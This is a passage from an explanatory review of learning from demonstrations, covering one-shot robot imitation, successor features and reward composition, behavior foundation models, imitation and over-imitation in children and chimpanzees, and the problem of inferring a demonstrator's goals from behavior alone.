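| Dreczkowski and colleagues, new tasks | 0 | 100 tasks with new objects, familiar types of skill | 68% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 human video | Tasks whose skills the training data lacked | 62% |

The success rates come from different tasks and robots, so the table can't rank the methods. The MT3 results show how far a robot can get on everyday tasks without inferring any aim, as long as the request names the task and someone has demonstrated something similar. In smaller controlled tests, MT3 with three demonstrations per task beat a single cloned policy trained on 50. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect cloning to overtake MT3 with enough data, because a network can share what it learns across tasks and MT3 can't.

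HOST beat the better of two other one-shot methods by 43 percentage points, although both used the same underlying network and received the same human videos, so having a demonstration is not enough by itself. Its lead over fine-tuning was much smaller. The best policy fine-tuned on 50 robot demonstrations per task reached 56% success, but it took four to five hours of recording and training for each task, while HOST needed 29 seconds on average. Fine-tuning also reduced success on previously learned tasks to 43%. HOST's developers ran these tests themselves and had to rebuild one of the competing methods.

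*ContextFlow* (2026) also reports matching fine-tuned VLAs without fine-tuning, but on new configurations, which may be a smaller step than new skills. A capable general model can't necessarily learn a task from one demonstration. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites an experiment in which a single demonstration gave no overall improvement when a language model controlled the robot directly.

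### Outside the family, or under new dynamics

*Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of "new task", a new variation of a training task and a task that training never included. Most of the high success rates in the table are for tasks closer to the first kind. Yu and colleagues say that their experiments don't show a robot learning an entirely new motion from one video. HOST is better evidence that a robot can learn the second kind, though it still failed in more than a third of trials.

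The reason behind a demonstration may also be missing from the family of training tasks. Suppose the person chose the red cup because it was clean, and no training task involved cleanliness. The policy will still pick one of the tasks it knows, and it gives the right one zero probability. *Instant Policy* has a similar built-in limit because its input contains shapes but no colors. It can't tell a red cup from a blue one of the same shape, whatever tasks it trains on. An IRL learner whose features leave out cleanliness fails in the same way, although a learner that keeps its rewards can combine them for some new tasks.

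More demonstrations help when the family does contain the answer. Instant Policy succeeded in 40% of trials on new objects of the same category when given demonstrations on one object, and in 90% when given four demonstrations on four different objects. The improvement presumably came from the differences between the objects, which showed which parts mattered.

Changed dynamics are harder to handle because they make the demonstration misleading. Vosylius and Johns rely on the demonstration to convey the environment's dynamics as well as the task, which is why their made-up training runs didn't have to be physically possible. Finn and colleagues suggest that a full demonstration of pushing helps partly because it reveals the object's mass and friction. Both uses of the demonstration depend on the physics being the same when the robot acts. MT3 often failed to put a book into a backpack because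 the flaps of similar-looking backpacks moved differently, and its replayed motion couldn't adjust.

The same thing would happen in the building with the locked door. Suppose a one-shot policy has trained on many buildings, and both demonstrations in each training pair come from the same building with the same doors locked. If someone shows it the left-hand route and then locks the left door, it will push the locked door, because the demonstrated route always worked in training. The remedy is to pair a demonstration from before a door is locked with one from after, and to include the lamp in the input. The policy could then learn to reach the demonstrated room by whichever route is open. It would need additional training pairs to handle a flooded corridor.

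## Combining learned rewards for tasks nobody demonstrated

One-shot imitation still needs someone to demonstrate each new task. A learner that infers rewards can sometimes perform a new task without a demonstration, because rewards are numbers that a program can add and reweight. Suppose one demonstrator in the building with two doors always goes to G for coffee, and another always goes to C for a sandwich. Adding their rewards gives the reward of someone who wants both, even though nobody demonstrated a trip to both places.

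The two copied policies are harder to combine. At S, the coffee policy goes left and the food policy goes right. If the actions were steering angles, their average would point at the wall between the doors. Choosing a policy at random gets the agent only one of the items. Someone who wants both needs to know that the right-hand route passes through C on the way to G, but neither policy contains that information.

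A learner that has added two rewards must still plan or train a policy for the sum, but successor features can save much of that work.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the weighted sum of features that many IRL methods use as a reward:

r = φ · w

If φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on list the features collected at each step, the return from taking action a in state s and then following a policy is

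Q(s, a) = average of (φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …) = ψ(s, a) · w

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, leaving the policy's *successor features*, ψ = average of (φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …). These are the same discounted totals as Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, but starting from a particular state and action. Since ψ doesn't depend on w, a learner that has stored ψ for a policy can evaluate that policy under any new weights with one multiplication per feature.

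In the building, the features are coffee (at G) and food (in C). The learner has stored a coffee policy and a food policy, each of which stays in place once there is no more reward for it to collect. A new user values coffee at 1 and food at 0.9. The table shows ψ at S for taking each first action and then following each stored policy.

| First action | Policy followed afterwards | Coffee | Food | Value under the new weights |
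|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Coffee policy | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Left | Food policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Coffee policy | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| Right | Food policy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

On its own, the coffee policy goes left and earns 0.9, and the food policy goes right and earns 0.81.

### Generalized policy improvement

*Generalized policy improvement* (GPI) takes, in each state, the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

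π(s) = the action a that maximizes the largest of ψ₁(s, a) · w, ψ₂(s, a) · w, …

At S the largest value is 1.62, so the agent goes right, picks up the sandwich in C and continues to G. Its return is 1.62, the highest possible and twice that of the food policy. The coffee policy would never have gone right by itself, but it has an action for every room, including B and C.

The weights can also be negative. If the user wants coffee but wants to avoid food, with weights of 1 and −1, going right is worth at most 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09, so the agent goes left.

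Barreto and colleagues prove that if every stored value is within ε of the truth, then in every state

value of the GPI policy ≥ value of the best stored policy − 2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 can cost up to 0.2. With no error, the combined policy is never worse than any stored one. A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy for the new weights:

regret ≤ [2 / (1 − γ)] × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest stored weights + ε)

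Here φ_max is the largest size of φ in any one step, which is 1 in the building. The nearest stored weights are the coffee policy's, (1, 0), at a distance of 0.9. So the bound is 18 even with no error, but the most anyone could earn in the building is 1.9. The bound is informative only for tasks very similar to a stored one.

GPI can also fail to find the best plan. Suppose someone moves the sandwich from C to a side room whose only door leads back to B. The coffee policy no longer passes the sandwich, so going right is worth 0.81 under either stored policy. Going left is worth 0.9, so the agent goes left. The best plan is to fetch the sandwich, return to B and continue to G, which earns 0.81 + 0.66 = 1.47. GPI does not find this plan because it only compares plans that take one action and then follow a single stored policy to the end, and neither policy collects both items.

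Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, illustrate the same limit with a commuter who passes two cafes. The commuter would never visit cafe A and then cafe B unless they already knew a route that connects them in that order.

### Tests with known rewards

In the 2016 experiments, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting some objects and avoiding others. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another method that reuses old policies, even when they had to learn the features from the first 20 tasks. That method earned about twice as much as Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

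A second test used a simulated arm with 12 target positions. The agent trained on only four, and its performance on the other eight also improved. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the features the unseen tasks required.

The 2020 experiment took place on a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects, each either coffee or food. The agent learned one policy for seeking coffee and one for seeking food. When the task was to seek coffee and avoid food, it immediately did fairly well, although it had never trained to avoid anything. An agent that trained on this task from scratch started badly but eventually overtook the first agent, as expected if GPI sometimes misses the best plan.

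In all these tests, the agents trained on rewards they could observe. A learner that has only demonstrations must also find the features and weights.

### Learning the pieces from other agents

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, recover them from recordings of several agents that share an environment but want different things. Their method assumes that each demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, and alternates between two steps:

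1. For each demonstrator, fit ψ and w so that exp(ψ(s, a) · w) is proportional to the probability of each recorded action. This is BC with a policy of a special form.
2. Find one set of features φ for all the demonstrators, such that φ(s, a) = ψ(s, a) − γ × (average ψ at the next step).

The second step computes φ from ψ, the reverse of the usual calculation. Each demonstrator's reward is then φ · w. A new agent can fit its own weights on the same features and include the demonstrators' policies in GPI.

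To test the inferred rewards, Filos and colleagues trained new agents on them in the original environments. The table shows average returns over three runs, where 1 is the return of an agent trained on the true reward. SQIL is an imitation method that also trains the agent in the environment.

| Method | Driving through a roundabout | Collecting coins in a grid | FruitBot (video game) |
|---|---|---|---|
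| BC | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| SQIL | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| GAIL | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Rewards inferred by Filos and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

Inferring rewards was clearly better only in the roundabout. In the coin grid, its lead over BC was about as large as the uncertainty, and in FruitBot it had no lead.

The coin grid also tested new tasks. Demonstrators had collected red coins or green coins, and the new tasks rewarded or penalized each color. With no practice, the agent scored 0.2 on collecting one color while avoiding the other and −0.4 on avoiding both, compared with 0 and −1 for SQIL. After one episode it scored 1, the maximum, on every task, while SQIL took 100 episodes. One episode was enough because the agent only had to fit the new weights. It fitted them to rewards received during that episode, so the test shows fast learning from a reward signal, not from a new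 demonstration.

Demonstrations of the wrong task did little harm to the agent with successor features. In a highway simulation where the other cars stood still, it did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, while cloning those cars worked badly.

Adding two demonstrators' weights can distort the balance between their goals. Filos and colleagues note that the size of w also reflects how greedily a demonstrator pursues its goal. Suppose the coffee drinker rarely makes mistakes (β = 50) and the sandwich eater often does (β = 10), and both value their item at 1. The inferred weights are about 50 and 10, so adding them makes coffee count five times as much as the sandwich. The learner needs a separate estimate of β, or a person who sets the balance.

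The method also requires each recording to be labeled with its demonstrator. It learns a separate ψ for each demonstrator, so the computation grows with the number of demonstrators. The features are correct only up to reward shaping, so the rewards are unreliable under new dynamics.

### Behavior foundation models

Storing one ψ per task becomes impractical with thousands of tasks. A *behavior foundation model*, as *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) defines it, trains without rewards on general data and approximates the best policies for many rewards, which a user specifies afterwards. Most of these models use a forward-backward representation, which approximates how often a policy will visit each state s′ after taking action a in state s:

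discounted visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

F and B are networks that each output a list of numbers, ρ is how common s′ is in the training data, and z is a list of numbers that selects one policy from a large family. For a new reward r, the model calculates

z = average of B(s) × r(s) over the training data

and then takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. The product F · z estimates the return, so F corresponds to ψ and z to w. The z for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their z's, so adding tasks takes one line of arithmetic.

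These models may also avoid the side-room mistake. GPI relies only on stored policies, whereas a behavior foundation model trains in advance on many values of z. If those include the value for coffee plus food, the model could already have learned to fetch the sandwich first.

The model can also find z from a demonstration. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) describes a direct way to do this, by searching for the z whose policy best predicts the demonstrated actions. This is behavioral cloning with very few adjustable numbers, where every candidate policy pursues some reward. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that such models can imitate new behavior from a few demonstrations without reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. In the paper's tests, the models matched and often surpassed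 the best imitation methods that learn from recordings alone, and produced each policy in seconds instead of hours.

According to *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024), the forward-backward approach had previously worked only on toy problems and relatively simple movement. In one set of tests, the paper's improved version matched agents trained on a single task with full access to the reward.

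Meta Motivo, the humanoid control model in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), learned partly from motion-capture recordings that contained no actions. It can track a motion, reach a pose or optimize a reward without further training. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) adds that the model can handle composite rewards, which combine several objectives. *OMG* (2026) notes that such models work close to the level of individual movements, so another system has to translate a spoken request into something they can follow.

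### When adding rewards gives the wrong behavior

If the features are coffee and food, no weights on them can express a wish for a quiet route. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) proves guarantees for tasks that the features can't express exactly, and shows that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as features. A learner could therefore use its inferred rewards as features, but they would still omit any concern that none of its demonstrators had.

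Behavior foundation models have a milder form of this problem, which *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models* calls "reward blurring". They compress every reward into the same fixed set of features. If B gives two neighboring spots nearly the same features, a reward for standing on one also rewards standing on the other.

A weighted sum of separate features for coffee and food can't represent some goals. Suppose someone wants coffee only with a sandwich, so that both together are worth 1 and either alone is worth 0. The weights on coffee and food would each have to be 0, but their sum would have to be 1. A designer can add a feature for having both items if the state records what the agent is carrying, but every stored policy then needs new successor features for it.

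Successor features describe what a policy collects in one environment, so they can become wrong when the dynamics change. If someone locks the left door and the user wants only coffee, the stored values still favor going left, and the agent pushes the door forever even though its reward weights are correct.

Barreto and colleagues note that w and ψ are separate, so the learner can keep w and relearn only ψ. In the locked building, it doesn't need a new policy once it has found out about the lock. Pushing left and then following the coffee policy collects nothing, while going right and then following it collects 0.81, so GPI goes right.

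Agrawal and colleagues instead try to make a behavior foundation model robust using only data from the original environment. Their simpler method assumes an adversary can shift a limited share of the demonstrator's time to the recorded states where the policy imitates worst, and chooses the z with the smallest error under that shift. They report large improvements over ordinary inference on three simulated bodies with altered dynamics.

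The method sets the adversary's share from a bound. If no action's outcome probabilities change by more than ε′ (in total variation distance, from 0 to 1), the share of time spent in different states changes by at most γε′ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 0.02, that is 18%. A locked door has ε′ = 1, which makes the bound 900%, too loose to be useful. The method also measures error against the demonstrator's original actions. It can prepare a policy for drifting into unusual states on a slippery floor, but at S the policy would still choose the left door.

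## Copying actions or pursuing goals in children, adults and apes

Children and apes also learn by watching others, and psychologists have long asked whether they copy what a demonstrator does or what the demonstrator achieves. In *imitation*, the observer reproduces the form of the action. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes *emulation* as trying to reproduce the action's result, possibly by other means.

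Imitation is close to copying a policy. Emulation covers both state matching and inferring a reward, because an emulator may reproduce a visible result without knowing why the demonstrator wanted it. Usage varies, however. Heyes (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Imitation*, reserves the word for copying body movements, which would exclude most robots that learn from demonstrations.

### Infants who finish what an adult started

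Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children aged 18 months with five objects he had built for the study, including a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard and a loop that could hang on a prong. Some children saw an adult perform the intended act three times. Others saw the adult try and fail three times, for example because a hand slipped off the dumbbell. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

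| What the children saw (10 per group) | Trials in which they performed the act |
|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% |
| Three failed attempts | 80% |
| The adult handling the object in another way | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

A clone trained on the failed attempts would have reproduced the slipping hand, and a state-matching learner would have left the dumbbell in one piece. The children pulled it apart, usually within a few seconds and with little trial and error. The third group shows that seeing an adult touch the toy was not enough to prompt this. Nine of the ten children in that group copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inward, so children of the same age did copy actions when they saw no aim behind them.

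Meltzoff then showed the failed attempt with the dumbbell to 60 more children. Of those who saw a person's hands slip off, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw a mechanical device with pincers make the same movements. He concluded that 18-month-olds attribute goals to people but not to machines. The comparison used one object and one odd device, so it supports the claim about people better than the claim about machines.

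Infants also seem to consider why an adult chose a particular method. *What's Special about Human Imitation* describes a 2002 experiment in which Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who turned on a light panel with her forehead. The infants copied the head-touch when her hands lay free on the table, but turned on the light with their hands when she had wrapped herself in a cloth as if she were cold. Psychologists call this *rational imitation*. An adult with free hands presumably had a reason to use her head, whereas the cloth explained the head-touch in the other case and didn't restrict the infants. A reward learner would likewise need to model which actions were available to the demonstrator.

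A later experiment, in which a barrier forced the adult's choice, found the same pattern in 12-month-olds. The interpretation is still open to dispute, because a cloth or a barrier also changes what infants look at. Infants may also need to put their hands on the table for support when they lean forward, and only the adult with free hands demonstrated this.

### Useless steps on a clear box

Horner and Whiten tested whether learners copy more when they can't see how something works. A person removed a bolt from the top of a box, poked a stick into the hole underneath, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The top hole was useless because a barrier blocked it, which learners could see in a clear box but not in an opaque one. The learners were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. Each saw the demonstration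 three times before trying the box. The table shows the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless hole.

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless step as soon as they could see that it did nothing. Those that started with the clear box still skipped the step on the opaque one, so they had carried over what they knew about the mechanism. The children performed the step in every condition, even though the adult had told them to get the sticker however they liked and had left the room.

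Emulation depended on what the chimpanzees already knew, just as re-optimizing a reward depends on a model of the dynamics. In separate tests, they usually chose a rake that would touch the food over one that wouldn't (median 80% correct) and avoided one blocked by a clear barrier (75%).

Critics object that poking sticks into holes comes naturally to chimpanzees, so they may have copied only where to poke. How they opened the door is some evidence of closer copying. Chimpanzees that had seen the person lift the door lifted it in a median of 96% of cases, compared with 33% for those that had seen the person slide it. But each group had only six animals. The demonstrator was human for both species, which may have made the children more likely to copy.

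Other experiments find that chimpanzees attend to results. In *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, researchers put a peanut at the bottom of a tube, where it would float up if the tube were filled with water. After watching someone pour water in from a bottle, chimpanzees could learn to spit water into the tube, which meant replacing the action they saw with their own. However, *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* questions whether children imitate and chimpanzees emulate. Chimpanzees copied local traditions from one another, and they failed to reproduce the movements in "ghost" experiments, where objects moved with no demonstrator in view. If they learned only from results, the demonstrator's absence shouldn't have mattered so much.

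### Over-imitation

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named the children's behavior in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. *Over-imitation*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines it as copying actions that the observer can see are unnecessary for the goal. By this definition, a chimpanzee that copies every action on an opaque box isn't over-imitating, because it can't tell which ones are necessary.

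Lyons and colleagues tried to stop children from copying useless steps. They trained 63 children aged three to five to spot "silly" steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for correct answers. The experimenter then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar device, using some visibly useless steps, and left the child alone to get the turtle out. On the three devices, the odds of operating the useless parts were 147, 22 and 5 times as high for children who had watched him as for children who hadn't.

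The habit survived two further tests:

- The experimenter said the study was over and, apparently in a hurry, asked the child to check whether the turtles were back inside. Over-imitation didn't fall significantly on two of the devices. On the third it fell, but children still operated the useless part four times as often as those who had never seen a demonstration.
- The experimenter warned 29 other children that he might do something silly and told them to do only what was necessary. They copied the useless steps about as often as the unwarned children. Each comparison involved only about 50 children, too few to rule out a moderate reduction.

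The adult unnecessarily turned a cage by an awkward handle on top, and 78% of the children who copied this step used an easier grip. They reproduced what happened to the device but chose their own movements, much as a state-matching robot does.

### Three explanations for the extra steps

A learner who assumes that the adult acts sensibly may infer that a useless step helps to open the box, which is a belief about the dynamics, or that the adult values the step for its own sake, which is a belief about the reward. A learner who doesn't know why the adult took the step may copy it to be safe. The main explanations of over-imitation roughly correspond to these three possibilities.

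Lyons and colleagues think children copy useless steps because they automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on a new object as necessary. This belief is mistaken in these cases, but it usually helps children learn about objects they couldn't work out alone. To test the idea, they built a device in two halves, and an adult did something useless to one half before taking the turtle from the other. Children copied the useless step much more often when a connector joined the halves. Without the connector, they operated the useless part no more than children who had seen no demonstration, presumably because they understood that one half couldn't affect the other across a gap. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites a consistent result, that children copied a useless step less often when the adult used a different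 tool for it.

But *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports evidence against the idea that children over-imitate because they mistakenly believe the useless step is necessary. In that study, 62% of the children over-imitated at least once, and those who copied the useless step rated it as more irrational than the others did, so they seem to have known that it was pointless.

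A social explanation fits this better. Children may copy to be like the adult, or because they think the steps are the proper way to do the task. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the second case, in which the child thinks everyone ought to perform the steps and leaving one out is a mistake. A laboratory could encourage copying. Hoehl and colleagues point out that children may want to do well in a special event, and may copy an odd step to show that they were paying attention.

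But social pressure can't fully explain over-imitation, since *Social Learning in the Real-World* found it in children and adults who didn't know they were taking part in an experiment. A 2025 study at Concordia University tested children aged 16 to 21 months and found little over-imitation and no sign that a wish to bond with their own group drove it. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* reports that the children's scores for ordinary imitation and for completing unfulfilled intentions were clearly correlated with each other, but neither was clearly correlated with over-imitation. Copying useless steps may therefore develop separately from the ability that Meltzoff studied.

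The third explanation is "copy all, refine later". Suppose a step takes 5 seconds, and skipping it when it is needed wastes 5 minutes. If there is a 10% chance that the step matters, skipping it wastes 30 seconds on average, so a learner who will open the box once should copy it. Someone who will open the box at least seven times should try skipping it, because there is a 90% chance that this saves 5 seconds on every use. If a clear wall lowers the chance that the step matters to 1%, skipping it wastes only 3 seconds on average, so even someone who will open the box once should skip it.

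This matches what the chimpanzees did. It explains the children's behavior only if they still thought the step might matter, perhaps because an adult had done it deliberately three times. It also fits the finding in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* that adults over-imitate more than preschoolers. Poor causal reasoning is unlikely to be the reason, since adults understand boxes better than children do, but adults have also met many devices whose workings they couldn't see.

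Each of these explanations can be true in different situations. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, but preferred the kind ones once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. This suggests that they first copied to learn the task and later chose whom to copy based on social preferences. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) likewise describes children as copying more or less closely depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a social convention.

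### How adults switch between copying and inferring

Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2020), in *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*, studied how adults choose between copying actions and pursuing goals. Participants watched another player choose among slot machines that gave out colored tokens. Only one color was worth money at any time, and the valuable color changed without warning. The other player knew which color it was, but the participants had to work it out or copy the player's choices. They then chose for themselves, sometimes with one machine unavailable.

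Suppose the machines give out tokens in these proportions:

| Machine | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The other player picks A when A and B are available. If green or blue were valuable, B would have been the better choice, so the valuable color must be red. Machine A then becomes unavailable. An imitator has learned nothing about how to choose between B and C, but an emulator picks C, which is four times as likely as B to give a red token. This is a version of the locked door example. As long as A is available and the valuable color stays the same, both strategies lead to the same choice, and copying takes less thought.

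The researchers compared models in which people only imitate, only emulate, or mix the two. The best model was a mixture:

chance of a choice = ω × (chance under emulation) + (1 − ω) × (chance under imitation)

The weight ω changes from moment to moment and rises with the reliability of emulation. If all the machines gave out nearly the same mixture of colors, knowing the valuable color would hardly help, so ω would fall and people would copy more. Using functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, the researchers found that activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the temporoparietal junction and the rostral cingulate cortex followed this reliability.

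The team got the same results with a second group of participants, in a replication whose plan they had registered in advance. But the best-fitting model was exploratory and not part of that plan, according to the description of the data on NeuroVault, an archive of brain images. The brain findings are correlations, so they don't show that these regions control the switch.

*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (2020) proposes another model of imitation, in which seeing someone choose an option raises its value for the observer, as if the observer had received a small reward. This would explain why people keep favoring a copied option for some time, but the added value wouldn't help them choose between B and C.

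Both studies test whether participants copy choices rather than movements, so they provide little evidence about why children poke sticks into useless holes. Emulation was also unusually easy in the slot-machine task because participants knew what each machine gave out and only three colors could be valuable. A robot that infers a reward usually has neither advantage, and the experiment doesn't show how the robot could judge how reliable its inference is.

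### The cost of working out a goal

*Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (Wu, Vélez and Cushman, 2022) proposes that people switch between copying a demonstrator directly and inferring the hidden mental states behind the behavior, and combine the results. A related commentary by Vélez, Wu and Cushman, *Representational exchange in social learning*, describes a trade-off between the amount of computation and the flexibility of its output. Inferring a goal takes more computation than copying an action, but the goal can guide behavior in many situations rather than one.

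In the building with two doors, suppose inferring the goal and planning for it takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1 in reward. If the left door is open, the effort is wasted because both strategies take the same route. If it is locked, planning earns 0.81 more than copying. Inferring the goal is therefore worth the effort if the chance of a locked door is above about 12%, provided the learner infers the right goal. If the learner is right only half the time and otherwise earns nothing when the door is locked, the threshold doubles to about 25%.

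The commentary applies this trade-off to a theory that people copy faithfully when they see an action as a ritual and flexibly when they see it as practical. Some behavior doesn't fit that division, such as when a cook follows a practical recipe exactly because working out the purpose of each step would take too long.

Copying and planning make different demands on machines than on people. Horner and Whiten's children copied the actions shown on a new box after three demonstrations, while the one-shot block-stacking network needed 140,000 training runs first. Planning may tire a person but take little compute for a machine with a good simulator. The point at which people switch from copying to inferring goals therefore doesn't show when a robot should switch.

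## What each choice does with human intent the demonstrations did not settle

Demonstrations can leave open what the demonstrator would want in a situation that never came up. Suppose a robot learns from a cleaner who crosses a room to clean a sink. A rug lies in the middle. Walking over it takes three steps and walking around it takes five, and the cleaner always walks around. The robot then works in another room, where a similar rug covers the only path to the sink.

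The cleaner may have had any of these reasons for the detour:

- *A value.* The cleaner doesn't want to dirty the rug.
- *A habit.* The rug was wet one week, and the cleaner never went back to the shorter route.
- *A constraint.* The cleaner's cart gets stuck on rugs.

If the cleaner avoided the rug out of habit, or because of a cart that the robot doesn't have, they would want the robot to walk straight over it. If they avoided the rug because they value it, their preference depends on how much they care about the rug compared with the sink.

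A cloned policy has learned to turn aside at the edge of a rug, so in the new room it will probably turn toward the wall. It repeats the cleaner's method even though that no longer leads to the sink.

A learner that infers a reward keeps a goal instead, but it has to guess part of that goal. Suppose it knows that a clean sink is worth 10 and each step costs 1, but must infer the cost of crossing the rug. The five-step detour earns 10 − 5 = 5, so any rug cost above 2 explains why the demonstrator took it. The table shows two such costs.

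| Cost of crossing the rug | Old room, around | Old room, across | New room, across | New room, leave the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | −13 | −13 | 0 |

Both rewards are in the feasible set, but one sends the robot over the rug and the other leaves the sink dirty. More recordings of the same detour would not help choose between them.

### Telling goals from mistakes

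Demonstrations in rooms with longer detours would narrow down the cost, but only if the cleaner is avoiding the rug on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior alone can't establish this. They give the learner every advantage by assuming it already knows what the person would do in every situation. They then describe the person as a pair, a reward R and a *planner* p that turns the reward into a policy:

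p(R) = π

The planner maps a reward to a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill, biases and habits. For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. The cleaner's behavior is therefore consistent with wanting to walk on rugs all day and being very bad at it.

This problem is worse than reward shaping. The learner already knows the person's whole policy, so observing the person in more environments can't solve it. If the learner accepts every planner as possible, then whatever it does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward that fits the person's behavior.

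An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always does what the cleaner does.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the cleaner does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
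- The reward is −1 for whatever the cleaner does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

For any planner-reward pair that explains the cleaner, applying the planner to the reward gives the cleaner's policy. That step adds only a few lines of code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a few more lines, so it is close to as simple as a pair can be.

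Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines of code. A cleaner who wants to protect the rug and plans sensibly is therefore about as simple to describe as one who wants to ruin it and always does the opposite of what would achieve that. We can't determine which goal the cleaner has by choosing the simpler explanation.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation of people's behavior has to specify the size of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay for chocolate, and explain why it changes the price of wine less. The reversed pair is a problem even if they are wrong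 about this.

Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand. Her opponent Bob bets as if he had a stronger one, and she calls. She may want to win money and call because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because his confidence suggests he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call. We could settle the question by looking at how Alice makes her decision, if we could tell which part of her brain represents the odds and which represents Bob's manner.

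### Assumptions, words and questions

People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and think machines will need them too.

IRL can lead to confident mistakes when it assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. Suppose the cleaner detours around the rug purely out of habit and has no objection to crossing it. Under a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, such a cleaner would take the longer route only 12% of the time. The chance of ten detours in a row would be less than one in a billion, so a learner using this model will rule out the true explanation after ten recordings.

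Other methods allow for specific kinds of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. They also consider it promising to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. When the model includes habits, new observations become useful again. If the cleaner still walks around the same spot after someone has taken the rug away, habit is the better explanation.

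Language can provide evidence missing from movement. If the cleaner says "I only do that because of the cart", the robot learns more than it would from another month of recordings. But speaking is also behavior, so the theorem applies to it too. The robot has to assume that the cleaner is sincere and understands their own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's reports of their values changed with the order of the questions, and in which people overlooked their own biases. An instruction may also fail to cover the new case. Someone who said "Keep off the rug" was probably thinking of a room with a way around it.

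A robot can instead ask when the problem comes up. Suppose it gives probability q to the rug cost of 4 and the remaining probability to the cost of 20, and asking costs the same as one step. Its expected rewards are:

- cross without asking: 3q − 13(1 − q)
- leave the sink: 0
- ask first: 3q − 1

Assuming the cleaner answers correctly, the robot should ask if q is between about 33% and 92%, leave the sink if q is lower, and cross if q is higher.

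A copying robot can also stop and ask, for example when several policies that fit its recordings disagree. If it asks about a rug and is told "Cross it," it learns the right action for that room, while a robot that infers rewards can use the same answer to rule out a high penalty for crossing rugs in every later room.

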